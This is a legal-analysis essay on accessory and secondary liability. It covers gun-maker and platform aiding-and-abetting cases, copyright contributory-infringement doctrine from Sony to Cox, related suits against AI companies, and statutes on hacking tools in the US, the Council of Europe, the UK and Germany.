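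The family came closer to alleging special treatment when they said that Google had reviewed and approved ISIS videos for a program that shared advertising revenue with the people who posted them. But they did not specify in their complaint how much money ISIS received, how many accounts Google had approved or what the videos contained, so the Court found no substantial help there either.

### Mexico's suit against the gun makers

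The Court returned to the question in *Smith & Wesson* (2025), this time under a statute that ruled out most other ways to hold the defendants liable. In 2005, after a series of lawsuits against gun companies over other people's crimes, Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars civil suits against gun makers and sellers over a third party's criminal misuse of a gun. The Act makes an exception if the company knowingly violated a state or federal statute on selling or marketing guns, and the violation was a proximate (that is, sufficiently direct) cause of the harm. Federal law punishes anyone who aids and abets a federal crime as if that person had committed it, so a manufacturer that aids a dealer's illegal sale can fall within the exception.

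Mexico has a single gun shop and issues fewer than 50 gun permits a year, but its government says that as many as 90% of the guns police recover at crime scenes there come from the United States. In 2021 it sued seven manufacturers, including Smith & Wesson, Colt and Glock. To get past the Act, it alleged that they were accomplices to illegal sales by American dealers, including sales to *straw purchasers*, who pretend to be buying a gun for themselves. A trial judge dismissed the suit, but an appeals court revived it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the appeals court held that Mexico had alleged both a violation and a sufficient causal link to its injuries. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed about the violation and did not decide the causal question.

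Mexico mainly alleged that the manufacturers knew which dealers were supplying traffickers and kept selling to them. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Court, doubted that this would be enough even if true. Direct Sales had actively encouraged a particular doctor to buy more, whereas Mexico itself said in its complaint that the manufacturers sold to honest and dishonest dealers on the same terms.

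She also found the allegation implausible. Manufacturers sell to distributors, who sell to dealers, and Mexico gave no reason to think that manufacturers keep track of individual dealers. Mexico did not name the dishonest dealers. Its complaint did cite a 2010 newspaper article that named the twelve dealers who had sold the most guns recovered at Mexican crime scenes, but the article said that sales volume or location might explain the list. Mexico had plausibly alleged only that the manufacturers knew some dealers broke the law, which the Court, as in *Taamneh*, regarded as indifference rather than assistance.

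Mexico's second complaint was that the manufacturers had failed to take steps such as barring dealers from selling guns in bulk to one customer, or from selling at gun shows and from their homes. The Court treated these as failures to prevent other people's crimes, and saw nothing special in them that would make the manufacturers accomplices.

The third set of allegations, about design and marketing, came closest to a capability-based theory. Mexico objected to AR-15 and AK-47 rifles, to a .50 calibre sniper rifle that cartels had used against the police and the military, and to Colt pistols with names such as El Jefe and Emiliano Zapata 1911. The Court replied that many ordinary consumers lawfully buy such rifles, and that Mexican names and images may appeal to law-abiding Hispanic Americans as well as to cartels. Mexico also complained that criminals could remove the guns' serial numbers.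 Federal law does not require numbers that resist removal, and the Court did not accept that omitting them showed a wish to help criminals.

This is consistent with the reasoning about machine guns in *Direct Sales*. If a product has a large lawful market, selling it is weak evidence of what the seller wants, no matter how well the product also suits criminals. The Court called the AR-15 the most popular rifle in the United States, though it may be more useful to a cartel than a hunting rifle.

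The decision leaves room for other suits. The Court was judging a complaint rather than evidence, and Mexico had accused several companies of helping unidentified dealers make unspecified sales. An accusation that broad required "pervasive, systemic, and culpable" help, so a suit about one manufacturer, one dealer and a series of known illegal sales should have to meet a lower standard. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson thought that Mexico failed mainly because it did not identify particular violations, and she left open whether the same practices could count as aiding and abetting in other legal settings. In Giffords Law Center's *SCOTUS refuses to grant gun industry unfettered immunity* (2025), the gun-violence prevention group's legal director said that it could still hold lawbreaking companies accountable. Justice Clarence Thomas suggested a stricter reading of the exception, under which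 a plaintiff might first need a separate finding that the company had broken the law.

### Does the rule reward indifference?

Under these decisions a supplier can know that its goods are helping criminals, profit from the sales and escape liability by treating all buyers alike. Judge John Parker argued against such a rule in the Fourth Circuit's *Backun v. United States* (1940), four months after Hand's opinion. Backun had sold stolen silverware in New York to a man he knew would take it to pawnbrokers in the South. Parker wrote that a seller who knows the buyer's criminal purpose cannot "wash his hands" of the crime by saying he only made a sale. He reasoned that someone who gave a criminal the means to commit a serious crime, knowing what they were for, would undoubtedly be guilty, and that being paid for them does not make the supplier innocent. He added that a person who sold a gun knowing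 the buyer planned to commit murder with it would not escape conviction by proving that the buyer had paid full price.

Parker also quoted a Connecticut court, which reasoned that a tradesman who equips a burglar for a particular burglary is guilty even if he sells thousands of the same implements for honest purposes. On this view, lawful uses protect a supplier only if he does not know what the customer is planning. This is close to Forge's means principle, which also condemns knowingly supplying the means of unjustified harm.

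Parker did not strictly need such a broad rule, since there was evidence that Backun had chosen this buyer because he would take the silver out of the state. The U.S. Supreme Court has never directly decided the gun seller's case. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014) it mentioned a gun-shop owner who sells to a criminal, "knowing but not caring" how the buyer will use the weapon, but expressed no view on the owner's guilt. In *Smith & Wesson* the Court cited the same passage when it said that incidental help is unlikely to count as aiding and abetting. The law firm Cahill notes in a memo that the Court's cases are in tension over whether an accomplice must act with purpose or only with knowledge.

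The rule may also give companies a reason not to check how their products are used. In *Taamneh*, the platforms appeared passive partly because they inspected very little content before users uploaded it. A platform that reviewed every video and knowingly let some ISIS recruitment through would have looked more like a participant. Mexico likewise accused the gun makers of a "see-no-evil" approach to their dealers.

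The reply is that every large supplier knows that some of its customers are criminals. The Court warned in *Taamneh* that if this knowledge were enough, any communications provider could be liable for any wrong its customers committed. Sellers would have to police their customers, and they would probably turn away many innocent ones because they would rather lose a sale than risk a ruinous lawsuit.

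This reply is convincing when a seller has only general knowledge, but much weaker when he knows what a particular buyer is doing. Alberico once refused credit to an alleged distiller named Morreale because his business was "too risky". If Alberico knew what that business was, he could have stopped selling sugar to Morreale without investigating anyone else. Perhaps the law should still tolerate such sales, because sugar is easy to find elsewhere and illegal distilling is a fairly minor crime. But that argument would not apply to someone who sells a gun knowing that the buyer plans to commit murder with it.

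A knowledge rule would not solve the problem of indifference either. If sellers were liable only for what they knew, they would have a reason to avoid finding out. Courts can treat someone who deliberately avoids confirming a strong suspicion as having known, but a company that never looks closely enough to suspect a particular dealer may still escape liability. A duty of reasonable care deals with this more directly because it can require a company to look, as can specific controls such as the morphine order forms. The 2005 Act protects gun makers from most claims of carelessness, but companies selling products without that protection could be liable for the same conduct.

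A chatbot's provider starts in roughly the same position as the sugar sellers and the social-media companies. It offers a service to the public on general terms, knowing that some people will misuse it. This is an obstacle for claims that ChatGPT aided a shooter, and *Cox v. Sony* raises a related question about an internet provider in copyright law. But the Court described the platforms in *Taamneh* as transmitting other people's information, whereas a chatbot writes its own answers. A provider can also learn of a specific planned attack, for instance if its staff read a conversation in which a user describes one. If it keeps answering that user's questions, it is no longer much like a phone company that knows only that some callers are criminals.

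*Direct Sales* is also harder to apply when one product does many things. Sugar and morphine were separate goods with separate markets, but a chatbot may offer cake recipes and advice on poisons under the same subscription. The provider resembles the sugar sellers if we consider who normally uses chatbots. But it may resemble the morphine wholesaler if we consider only the people who normally ask how to poison someone without being caught, at least when the provider has encouraged such requests.

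## Video recorders, internet access and chatbots: copyright law's test for tools

In *Direct Sales*, the U.S. Supreme Court treated the nature of morphine as evidence of what its seller wanted. American copyright law has a more developed version of the same reasoning. Someone who copies a film, song or article without the copyright owner's permission *infringes* the copyright, unless an exception applies. A company that supplies the means of copying may be liable for its customers' infringement, which is called *contributory infringement*. The Copyright Act does not expressly provide for this liability, so judges had to work out its limits, and the Supreme Court did much of this in three cases about a video recorder, file-sharing software and an internet connection. News publishers, authors and film companies have since tried to hold AI companies liable for what their users copy.

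### A recorder with lawful uses

In 1976 Universal and Disney sued Sony over the Betamax, one of the first home video recorders. They argued that people were using it to copy the studios' films and programmes from television, and that Sony was liable because it sold the machine knowing this would happen. The studios wanted damages and an order stopping its sale, but made no claim against Betamax owners.

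Both sides surveyed owners in 1978 and found that most mainly recorded programmes to watch once at a more convenient time and then erase, a practice called *time-shifting*. Many also kept collections of tapes. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the studios with reasoning close to the primary-purpose test. It held that a video recorder's primary purpose was to copy television programmes, and that virtually all of those programmes were under copyright.

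The Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to four in *Sony Corp. of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984). Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, borrowed a rule from patent law. Someone who knowingly sells a part specially made for an infringing machine is liable for the infringement, but someone who sells a "staple article" of commerce, an ordinary product with substantial lawful uses, is not. The owner of a patent on a method of curing ham, for example, cannot stop a shop from selling salt. Otherwise patent owners could control the sale of things they had not invented.

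Stevens saw a similar danger in the studios' claim. Universal and Disney together accounted for well under 10% of television programming, yet a ruling in their favour would have given them power over a machine that people also used to record everyone else's programmes. Many of the other owners had no objection to home recording, including the professional baseball, football, basketball and hockey leagues and Fred Rogers, whose children's programme reached more than three million families a day.

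The majority held that Sony was not liable for selling a product "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The Betamax had two such uses. People could record programmes whose owners allowed it, and they could time-shift other programmes without permission. The majority ruled that time-shifting was *fair use*, an exception that permits some copying without the owner's consent, partly because the studios had not shown that it was likely to harm them.

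The Betamax decision left unclear how much lawful use a product needs. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, points out that Stevens worded the standard in three different ways in three consecutive sentences. A product is protected under the first wording if people widely use it for legitimate purposes, under the second if it is merely capable of substantial noninfringing uses, and under the third if it is capable of commercially significant noninfringing uses. A new product that pirates adopt before anyone else could fail the first standard but pass the second. The majority did not have to choose among the three because most people used the Betamax for time-shifting.

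According to Ochoa, a law professor, the justices first voted 5–4 for the studios, but Justice Sandra Day O'Connor then changed her mind. The United States had about 800,000 video recorders at the time of the trial, and shops had sold about 10 million by the time the Court first heard the case.

### Software aimed at Napster's users

If substantial lawful uses always protected the maker, a company could build its business on infringement and point to a few lawful uses when someone sued. Film and music companies accused Grokster and StreamCast of doing roughly that. Both gave away software that let people copy files directly from one another's computers. The plaintiffs' statistician found that copyrighted works made up nearly 90% of the files available on one network. The two companies replied that some musicians welcomed free copying, and that people could also use the software to share works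 that are out of copyright, such as Shakespeare's.

The Ninth Circuit, perhaps influenced by the Supreme Court's reversal of its decision in *Sony*, ruled for the companies. It thought a product's substantial lawful uses protected its distributor unless the distributor knew of specific infringements and failed to act. Grokster and StreamCast did not know which files people were copying, because the files never passed through their computers.

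The Supreme Court unanimously set this ruling aside in *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd.* (2005). Justice David Souter explained that *Sony* only stops courts from presuming bad intent from the sale of a product with substantial lawful uses. Courts may still consider other evidence of intent. A company is liable for *inducement* if it distributes a product to promote its use for infringement and shows that aim through its statements or other active steps, even if the product also has lawful uses.

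Souter emphasised three kinds of evidence. The first was that both companies tried to attract users of Napster, an earlier file-sharing service that was notorious for infringement and that copyright owners were suing. StreamCast drafted an advertisement that read, "When the lights went off at Napster ... where did the users go?" The Court did not need to know whether StreamCast ran it, because even an unpublished draft can show what a company is trying to do.

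The second kind of evidence was that neither company had tried to filter out copyrighted files. StreamCast had even blocked the internet addresses of organisations it suspected of monitoring its networks for infringement. The third was that the companies sold advertisements that appeared while people used the software, so their income grew with the amount of copying, most of which was illegal. Souter did not think that a lack of filters or a reliance on advertising would be enough alone, and plenty of honest companies do earn more when people use their products more. But he thought that these facts, together with the pursuit of Napster's users, made the companies' unlawful aim "unmistakable".

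Because this evidence of inducement was so strong, the Court did not decide whether the software had enough lawful uses to pass the *Sony* test. The plaintiffs had argued that the remaining 10% of files should not count as substantial. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by two colleagues, thought there was little more than anecdotal evidence of lawful use. The Court has never decided whether a product that people use overwhelmingly for infringement can pass.

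### Cox and its subscribers

Copyright owners next sued companies that connect people to the internet. One suit reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), with a Sony company among the copyright owners. Cox has about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a tracking firm sent it 163,148 notices, each identifying a Cox connection that someone had apparently used to infringe copyright.

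Cox warned a subscriber after the second notice, suspended service after several more, and could disconnect the subscriber permanently after thirteen. During that period, it disconnected 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. The music companies also cited employees who were unwilling to act on the notices because they wanted to protect revenue. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement the notices identified.

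A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion for 10,017 works. The Fourth Circuit ordered a new trial on the amount but agreed that Cox was liable for contributory infringement, because it had kept supplying internet access to people it knew were infringing.

The Supreme Court reversed on 25 March 2026. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of the nine justices, held that a provider is liable for contributory infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or that the service is "tailored to" infringement, meaning that it is not capable of substantial or commercially significant lawful uses.

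The majority found neither here. Cox had discouraged infringement, however feebly, and people use the internet for many other things. Knowing about the infringement and failing to do enough about it did not make Cox liable. The rule is stricter than the one in *Taamneh*, where the Court also rejected liability but declined to draw a bright line.

### Capability as proof of intent

Like *Direct Sales*, the *Cox* test is based on intent and uses capability as evidence of it. If a device is good only for infringement, a court may presume that its seller intended infringement, even if the seller never said so, because there is no other reason to sell it.

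Capability can count against a seller only when the product has no *substantial lawful use*. A product has such a use if it has enough real or possible lawful use that supplying it does not by itself show bad intent. In that case, how much harm the product can also do does not matter under the test, and the copyright owner needs other evidence of bad intent, such as StreamCast's advertisements.

This makes the copyright test much easier to pass than the primary-purpose test. Suppose people use a program for infringement nine times in ten and otherwise use it to share their own recordings. Most observers would call its main purpose harmful, but its distributor could still argue that sharing those recordings is a substantial lawful use. The Ninth Circuit made primary purpose decisive in the Betamax case, but the Supreme Court rejected that approach. A product that can do many things will therefore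 almost always pass, whatever people mostly use it for.

The word "tailored" makes the rule sound narrower than it is. In ordinary English, a service designed for pirates is tailored to piracy even if it has a few innocent uses, but under the majority's definition it is not. Evidence about its design might still help to prove inducement. Thomas cited Ginsburg's opinion in *Grokster*, written for only three justices, for the two routes to liability, but Ochoa notes that Ginsburg did not use the word "tailored" or suggest that there were only two routes.

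Goldstein (2026), in *Prof. Goldstein on Cox v. Sony (Excerpt from His Treatise)*, calls the decision "ill-considered" and thinks it will serve neither copyright owners nor users. Ochoa also criticizes it, but sees some benefit in a clear rule that lower courts should find relatively easy to apply.

### What a continuing service can learn

Ochoa's main objection is that the majority treated a service as if it were a product. Once Sony had sold a Betamax, it had no further contact with the buyer. It knew that some buyers would infringe but couldn't know which. An internet provider may know just as little about a new subscriber, but it keeps serving that subscriber and may learn more. Ochoa thinks the Court should have considered whether a provider has to stop serving a particular user once it learns that the user intends to infringe.

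Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, would have let courts take such knowledge into account. She thought the majority had no good reason to limit contributory infringement to inducement and tailored services, because *Grokster* had expressly left room for other rules based on fault. She argued that under the ordinary law of aiding and abetting, a court can sometimes infer intent when a company helps despite being substantially certain that a wrong will result. Like Judge Parker in *Backun*, she gave the example of someone who supplies a gun knowing that the recipient will shoot somebody with it.

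She gave the example of a customer who tells a shop that he needs a new internet connection because another provider cut him off after years of piracy. Under the majority's rule, the shop can sell him one without fear of liability. She also objected that the majority had made part of a 1998 statute pointless. Congress had protected internet providers from liability if they adopted a reasonable policy for disconnecting repeat infringers, and a provider hardly needs that protection if it faces no realistic risk of being held liable. Thomas replied that the statute only created defences and did not make anyone liable.

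Sotomayor still agreed that Cox should win, because the notices identified internet connections, not the people using them. The infringer in a family home might be a parent, a child or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Cox also served hospitals, university housing and smaller internet companies with thousands of users. Ochoa prefers her approach and adds that losing internet access is a disproportionate penalty for alleged copyright infringement.

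Both of these reasons for sparing Cox are weaker for a chatbot's provider. The provider can link each request to an account, and can refuse one request without cutting off the user or their household. It may still not know whether an answer infringes, since fair use may protect a critic who quotes a paragraph but not someone who republishes the whole article. But the majority's rule does not depend on how much a provider knows or how easily it could act, so it protects a chatbot's provider as fully as it protects an internet company.

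### Chatbots that repeat newspaper articles

Copyright disputes over chatbots involve two kinds of copying. The first is by AI companies, which copy enormous numbers of texts to train their models. Because they do this copying themselves, it raises a question of direct liability, which the test in *Sony* and *Cox* does not govern. A model's lawful uses do not settle whether its maker broke the law in training it, just as a company that steals the steel for its kitchen knives is guilty of theft however harmless the knives are. The *Cox* test matters only for the second kind, copying by someone else, as when a user asks a chatbot for an article and the user, not the provider, counts as the infringer.

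*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. The *Daily News* of New York, several other local newspapers and the Center for Investigative Reporting brought similar suits. The plaintiffs alleged that the companies had trained models on their articles without permission, and that the models sometimes repeated long passages almost word for word. Their main claim was that the companies had infringed copyright themselves. They added contributory infringement as an alternative, in case a court decided that users infringed when they obtained such passages and the companies did not.

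In *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation*, OpenAI and Microsoft asked the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York to dismiss the contributory infringement claims, arguing among other things that their models, like the Betamax, had substantial lawful uses. Judge Sidney Stein refused in April 2025, for three reasons.

One was that the request came too early. Courts had decided *Sony* after a trial and *Grokster* after both sides had gathered evidence, whereas Stein had to assume the allegations were true and decide only whether they supported a plausible claim. The *Times* had attached more than 100 pages of examples to its complaint and said it had told the companies that their tools were infringing.

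Stein also thought that *Sony* and *Grokster* did not cover the publishers' legal theory, because the publishers relied on *material contribution* rather than trying to prove intent from the nature of the product. Under that standard, a company was liable if it knew or had reason to know of an infringement and substantially helped with it. According to Ochoa, the federal appeals courts had used the standard for more than fifty years.

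His remaining reason was that a chatbot differs from a video recorder. OpenAI has a continuing relationship with its users, because its models respond to each prompt. The publishers also alleged that OpenAI had built its models from their articles, whereas the Betamax was not built from copied television programmes. Stein compared OpenAI with the producer of an early film of *Ben-Hur*, which the Supreme Court held liable in 1911. The producer had filmed the story without permission and sold the film for cinemas to show, so it had supplied the work itself and not just a means of copying it.

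Chatbots do differ from the Betamax, which can copy a programme only if somebody broadcasts it. A chatbot may reproduce an article it has memorised without the user supplying any of the text. But this difference may support more than the publishers' contributory claim. If OpenAI supplied the article and its model produced the copy, OpenAI looks more like the infringer than like someone who helped one. Direct infringement requires neither knowledge nor intent, so lawful uses and innocent motives would not be a defence.

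The user-intent test also works differently for chatbots. A Betamax owner chose which programme to record, whereas someone who asks a chatbot to explain a news story may receive several paragraphs of a newspaper's article without wanting or recognising them. That user might still infringe, since infringement does not depend on intent, but it would be odd to say the chatbot merely did what the user intended.

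### The claims after *Cox*

After *Cox*, the second of Stein's reasons no longer held, because material contribution is neither inducement nor supplying a tailored service. His other reasons were not enough on their own to sustain the claims. Evidence gathered later could not support a theory the Supreme Court had rejected, and Cox was not liable even though it had a continuing relationship with its users.

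The publishers gave up the claims. *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim*, a post on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright cases, describes the ruling that followed in August 2026. Stein dismissed the material-contribution claims of the *Times* and the *Daily News* with prejudice, so they cannot bring them again. He also refused to let the two publishers add new theories of contributory infringement against Microsoft, because they had not shown good cause for changing their complaints. The refusal therefore does not show whether those theories would have succeeded.

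The Center for Investigative Reporting and Ziff Davis also dropped their contributory claims, although Stein dismissed Ziff Davis's claims about some newer models, including GPT-5, without prejudice, so it could file them again. The ruling did not dismiss the publishers' claims that OpenAI had itself infringed their copyrights.

Other plaintiffs have also retreated. The blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, in *Cox Communications decision continues to wipe out contributory infringement claims*, added Advance Local's media companies to the list and predicted that most such claims against AI companies would end in withdrawal or dismissal. It thought that an argument based on tailoring would almost certainly fail, because AI systems can also create non-infringing works. The law firm Arnold & Porter agrees that general-purpose AI tools have substantial lawful uses. But its *Supreme Court Narrows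 Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) advises that a developer could still be liable if it promoted infringing uses or built a workflow specifically for unauthorised copying, and that a court might look for evidence of this in the developer's internal messages.

Midjourney, which makes an AI image generator, has tried to use *Cox* against film and television companies. *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (Mealey's, 2026) reported in July that Midjourney had asked a Los Angeles court for judgment on the companies' contributory infringement claim. Midjourney argued that no evidence showed that it had displayed copyrighted material or encouraged users to produce it.

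Because this argument is about inducement, what a company shows its customers can matter more than what its model can do. If two companies offer the same image model, and one advertises it with landscapes while the other uses famous cartoon characters and invites customers to make more of them, the second is much more likely to be held liable, even though both products can produce the same pictures.

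Safeguards matter for the same reason. Grokster's failure to filter files helped to show that it wanted users to infringe copyright, while Cox's warnings were evidence against such intent. A company is not liable merely for having no filters, but if it has also tried to attract infringers, as StreamCast did, the lack of filters makes its claim of innocence harder to believe.

### Ignored notices and shared profits

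One early decision is hard to reconcile with this reading of *Cox*. The photographer Michael Grecco's company sent X more than 100 notices about his photographs on the platform, then sued, alleging that X had done nothing. On 31 March 2026, six days after *Cox*, a federal court in California let the company's contributory infringement claim go ahead. According to Frankfurt Kurnit (2026), a law firm, the court distinguished *Cox* in a footnote, reasoning that Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement.

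The firm reads the decision, at least provisionally, to mean that *Cox* does not protect a company that is wilfully blind to specific infringements. That would be a sensible limit, but the Supreme Court did not clearly adopt it. Thomas said that knowledge and too little action are not enough for liability, and he mentioned Cox's warnings only as evidence that it had not induced anyone to infringe. A company that ignores every notice may be more culpable than Cox without having encouraged infringement.

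X also differs from Cox because it hosts the pictures and can remove them. Ochoa points out that hosting companies may be directly liable for infringing copies, so he expects them to keep responding to notices whatever happens to the law on contributory infringement.

Copyright owners can also still allege *vicarious liability*, which *Cox* did not address. A company is vicariously liable if it has the right and ability to supervise the infringement and profits directly from it, even if it doesn't know about the infringement or want it. The Fourth Circuit had rejected this claim against Cox because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whether or not they infringed.

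A chatbot provider that charges a flat subscription could make the same argument about profit, but it has far more control over what its product does. Ochoa expects some courts to be more receptive when a service earns money from advertisements. If they are, the providers of two chatbots with the same abilities and safeguards could face different liability because of how they earn money.

### One script in a toolkit

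A suit against the chip company NVIDIA shows another way around the protection *Cox* gives general-purpose products. NVIDIA offers customers a software toolkit, the NeMo Megatron Framework, for building and training language models. A group of authors alleged that the toolkit included scripts, or small programs, for downloading a collection of text called The Pile and preparing it for training. They also alleged that The Pile contained pirated copies of their books. NVIDIA replied that the toolkit as a whole, like Cox's internet service, was a general-purpose product with many legitimate uses.

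In May 2026 a federal court in California refused to dismiss the contributory claim against NVIDIA. Frankfurt Kurnit notes that the authors challenged only the scripts, not the whole toolkit. Accepting their allegations as true, the court found it plausible that the scripts had no lawful use, which would make them a service tailored to infringement. The authors separately accuse NVIDIA of direct copying for using pirated books to train its own models. The contributory claim concerns copying by NVIDIA's customers, who may infringe when they run the scripts. The *Cox* test can therefore apply to training when one company supplies the means and another does the copying.

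The ruling implies that a product's many lawful uses do not protect every part of it. This seems right when the part is separate and has a single job, like a device in a locksmith's toolbox that can only open stolen safes. If lawful uses protected every part, a company could protect almost any piracy tool by bundling it with enough useful software.

But the argument would go too far if plaintiffs could divide products however they liked. The studios could have described the Betamax as a harmless machine for recording baseball combined with an illegal one for recording Disney films, and *Sony* would then have protected nobody. The NVIDIA ruling doesn't go nearly that far, because the scripts were distinct programs that the company had allegedly written for one task. The court decided only that the authors could try to prove their case, and the scripts may still turn out to have lawful uses,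 depending on what else The Pile contains and what customers do with it.

A chatbot's ability to recite a newspaper article is harder to separate from the rest of the tool. No engineer wrote a program to recite that article, and the same model also answers questions about cooking. A feature that a provider deliberately added, such as a button for retrieving the full text of paywalled articles, would be much closer to NVIDIA's scripts. Deciding what counts as "the tool" is a problem outside copyright too, but in copyright cases the NVIDIA ruling gives plaintiffs a reason to look for parts that somebody built for a single use.

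## Hacking tools and AI models that find security flaws

The authors who sued NVIDIA could point to scripts that allegedly served only an unlawful purpose. Programs that find security flaws are harder to judge, even when they do only one thing, because attackers and defenders both need it done. Companies pay *penetration testers* to break into their networks and report how they did it, and the testers use much of the same software as criminals. For instance, administrators run a free program called nmap to see what a stranger could learn about their computers, and attackers often run it to learn the same things before an attack.

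Breaking into a computer is a crime if the owner has not agreed to it, and the program used to break in does not show whether the owner agreed. A law against hacking tools therefore has to identify them by something else, such as how the maker designed or advertised them, who buys them, or what the supplier intended or believed.

### Four definitions of a forbidden tool

Section 1201 of title 17 of the US Code, which Congress passed in 1998, deals with hacking that breaks the technical locks on copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film disc. It bans selling or otherwise trafficking in a product that meets any one of three conditions: its maker designed it primarily to break such locks, it has only a "limited commercially significant purpose or use" apart from breaking them, or the seller markets it for breaking them.

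The clause about commercial purpose comes close to a pure capability-based theory, since a well-meaning seller still breaks the law if hardly anyone has another reason to buy the product. It is also stricter than the *Sony* test, because a product with a few real lawful uses may still fail it. The section also covers parts of products, so a company can't get around the law by selling a film-copying program inside a photo editor.

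Many European countries, along with the United States, Canada and Japan, signed the Budapest Convention on cybercrime in 2001. Article 6 requires countries that join to punish people who make, sell, distribute or possess tools "designed or adapted primarily" for breaking into computers, intercepting private data, damaging data or seriously disrupting a system. The requirement applies only if the person intends the tool to be used for such a crime. Someone who sells the network scanner nmap to a gang falls outside Article 6 even if he hopes the gang succeeds, because nmap wasn't designed primarily for crime, though he might be guilty as an accomplice. A researcher who collects viruses to study them also falls outside it, because he doesn't intend them to be used for a crime.

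Article 6 adds that it does not make anyone liable for supplying or having a tool for a purpose such as authorised testing or protecting a computer system. The intent requirement already protects these people. For passwords and access codes, the article drops the condition about design and relies on intent alone, which makes sense because a password works equally well for its owner and a thief.

Section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies to "any article", including any program or electronic data, whatever its design. Making or supplying an article is a crime if the person intends it to be used in a computer misuse offence. Supplying one is also a crime if the supplier believes it is likely to be used that way, even if they would prefer it not to be. Parliament created these offences in the Police and Justice Act 2006, with a maximum sentence of two years. That Act also made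 it a crime to obtain an article in order to supply it for hacking, and the Serious Crime Act 2015 extended this to people who obtain one for their own hacking.

The rule about belief is roughly what Judge Parker wanted in *Backun* for sellers who know what a buyer is planning.

Germany added section 202c to its Criminal Code in 2007. It punishes anyone who prepares to spy on or intercept data by making, obtaining, selling or distributing a computer program whose purpose is to commit such a crime. The original maximum sentence was one year. Like the American law on drug paraphernalia, the section makes guilt depend on an object's purpose but does not specify who decides what that purpose is.

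| Law | What makes a tool forbidden | What the accused must intend or believe | Authorised testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, section 1201 | Design, lack of other commercial purpose, or marketing for breaking copy protection | Nothing about what a particular customer will do | Exempts tools made solely for authorised security testing |
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | Design or adaptation primarily for computer crime | Intends its use in a computer crime | Expressly exempt |
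| UK, section 3A | Nothing: any article can qualify | Intends criminal use or, when supplying, believes it likely | No exemption, but authorised access is not an offence |
| Germany, section 202c | A criminal purpose | Expects criminal use and at least accepts it | No separate exemption, but authorised access is not an offence |

### The German court on suitability and purpose

The German government's explanation of its bill said that a program need not be meant exclusively for crime, as long as crime was also one of its objective purposes. This worried the upper house of parliament, which thought the law might criminalize honest security work. The government replied that the law did not cover programs with no clearly criminal purpose, and a parliamentary committee added that it covered only programs made primarily for these crimes.

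Three people were not reassured and complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. One managed a security company whose penetration testers used both general analysis tools and malicious software from anonymous hacker forums. Another was a Berlin computing professor who gave his students security tools, including nmap, and put such tools on his website for anyone to download. He assumed that a small proportion of his students used them to break into other people's computers. When he heard of cases, he reminded the students of the law and told them to stop. The third was a Linux user who feared that merely installing nmap was a crime.

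In May 2009, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear the complaints because the law did not apply to what any of the three complainants was doing (*2 BvR 2233/07*). This gave them the interpretation they needed, even though they lost the case.

The court held that a program does not have a criminal purpose just because it is suitable, or even especially suitable, for committing crimes. The judges cited dictionaries, including the Grimm brothers', that define a purpose as something a person aims at, whereas a program can be suitable for a crime nobody had in mind. They then compared section 202c with a German law on counterfeiting equipment, which refers expressly to whether equipment is suitable for forgery. Legal commentators read even that law narrowly, so that it does not cover a good colour copier merely because a forger could use one. For hacking software, the legislature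 chose the stricter word "purpose" and said repeatedly that suitability was not enough. Convicting people on suitability alone would therefore violate the constitutional rule against stretching a criminal law beyond its wording.

The court looked to the purpose of the person who developed or modified the program, but required some outward sign of it. The sign could be in the program itself, or in sales and advertising clearly aimed at illegal use. On advertising, the court cited a scholar who had noted parallels in copyright law and American case law. Treating advertising as evidence of purpose resembles the inducement rule in *Grokster*.

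The German approach differs from *Posters 'N' Things*, where the U.S. Supreme Court looked at how customers in general were likely to use an item. If most people who downloaded nmap were criminals, an American court applying the paraphernalia approach might conclude that its purpose had changed. Under the German approach, nmap would still be a security tool because its developers made it to be one.

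The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, had told the court that nobody can assign a program a single purpose, because its purpose depends on the situation in which it is used. Germany's main computer science society made a similar point. Looking at the developer's intention avoids only some of this difficulty, because developers of malicious software are often anonymous and courts have to infer their intentions from where the software appears and how it is distributed. The court was willing to assume that the software from hacker forums had a criminal purpose, partly because of where it came from. Two copies of the same code could then seem to have different purposes, as two identical rifles do on Heyndels's account.

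The security manager was nevertheless allowed to obtain that software. He was not preparing a crime, because his company broke into networks only with their owners' consent. The court said this was true even if other users of the same forum probably had bad intentions. Under German law, courts therefore first consider the developer's intent, to classify the program, and then the intent of the person who obtains it or passes it on.

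### A penetration-testing program under each law

A company might sell security firms a standard program that checks networks for known flaws, and offer a free version that anyone can download. The American law will usually not apply, because most penetration tests do not involve copy protection. Even if a test did, the law would not prohibit the program, because the company designed it for testing and advertises it to security firms, and plenty of them buy it for that purpose. That would change if the company advertised the free version as a way to unlock films.

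The program is also permitted under the Budapest Convention and the German law because its designers did not make it primarily for crime. The convention's explanatory report says that limiting the offence to tools made primarily for crime is enough on its own to "usually exclude dual-use devices".

British law is less clear, because supplying a program can be an offence if the supplier believes that criminal use is likely. Suppose a lecturer in England gives the program to 200 students and expects one in a hundred to misuse it. He thinks any particular student is very unlikely to misuse it, but there is about an 87% chance that at least one will. Section 3A refers to a belief that "it", the article supplied, is likely to be used in an offence. This wording favours the lecturer, because each student receives a separate copy. Any other reading would make it nearly impossible to publish security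 software in Britain, since a program with a million downloads is almost certain to reach some criminals.

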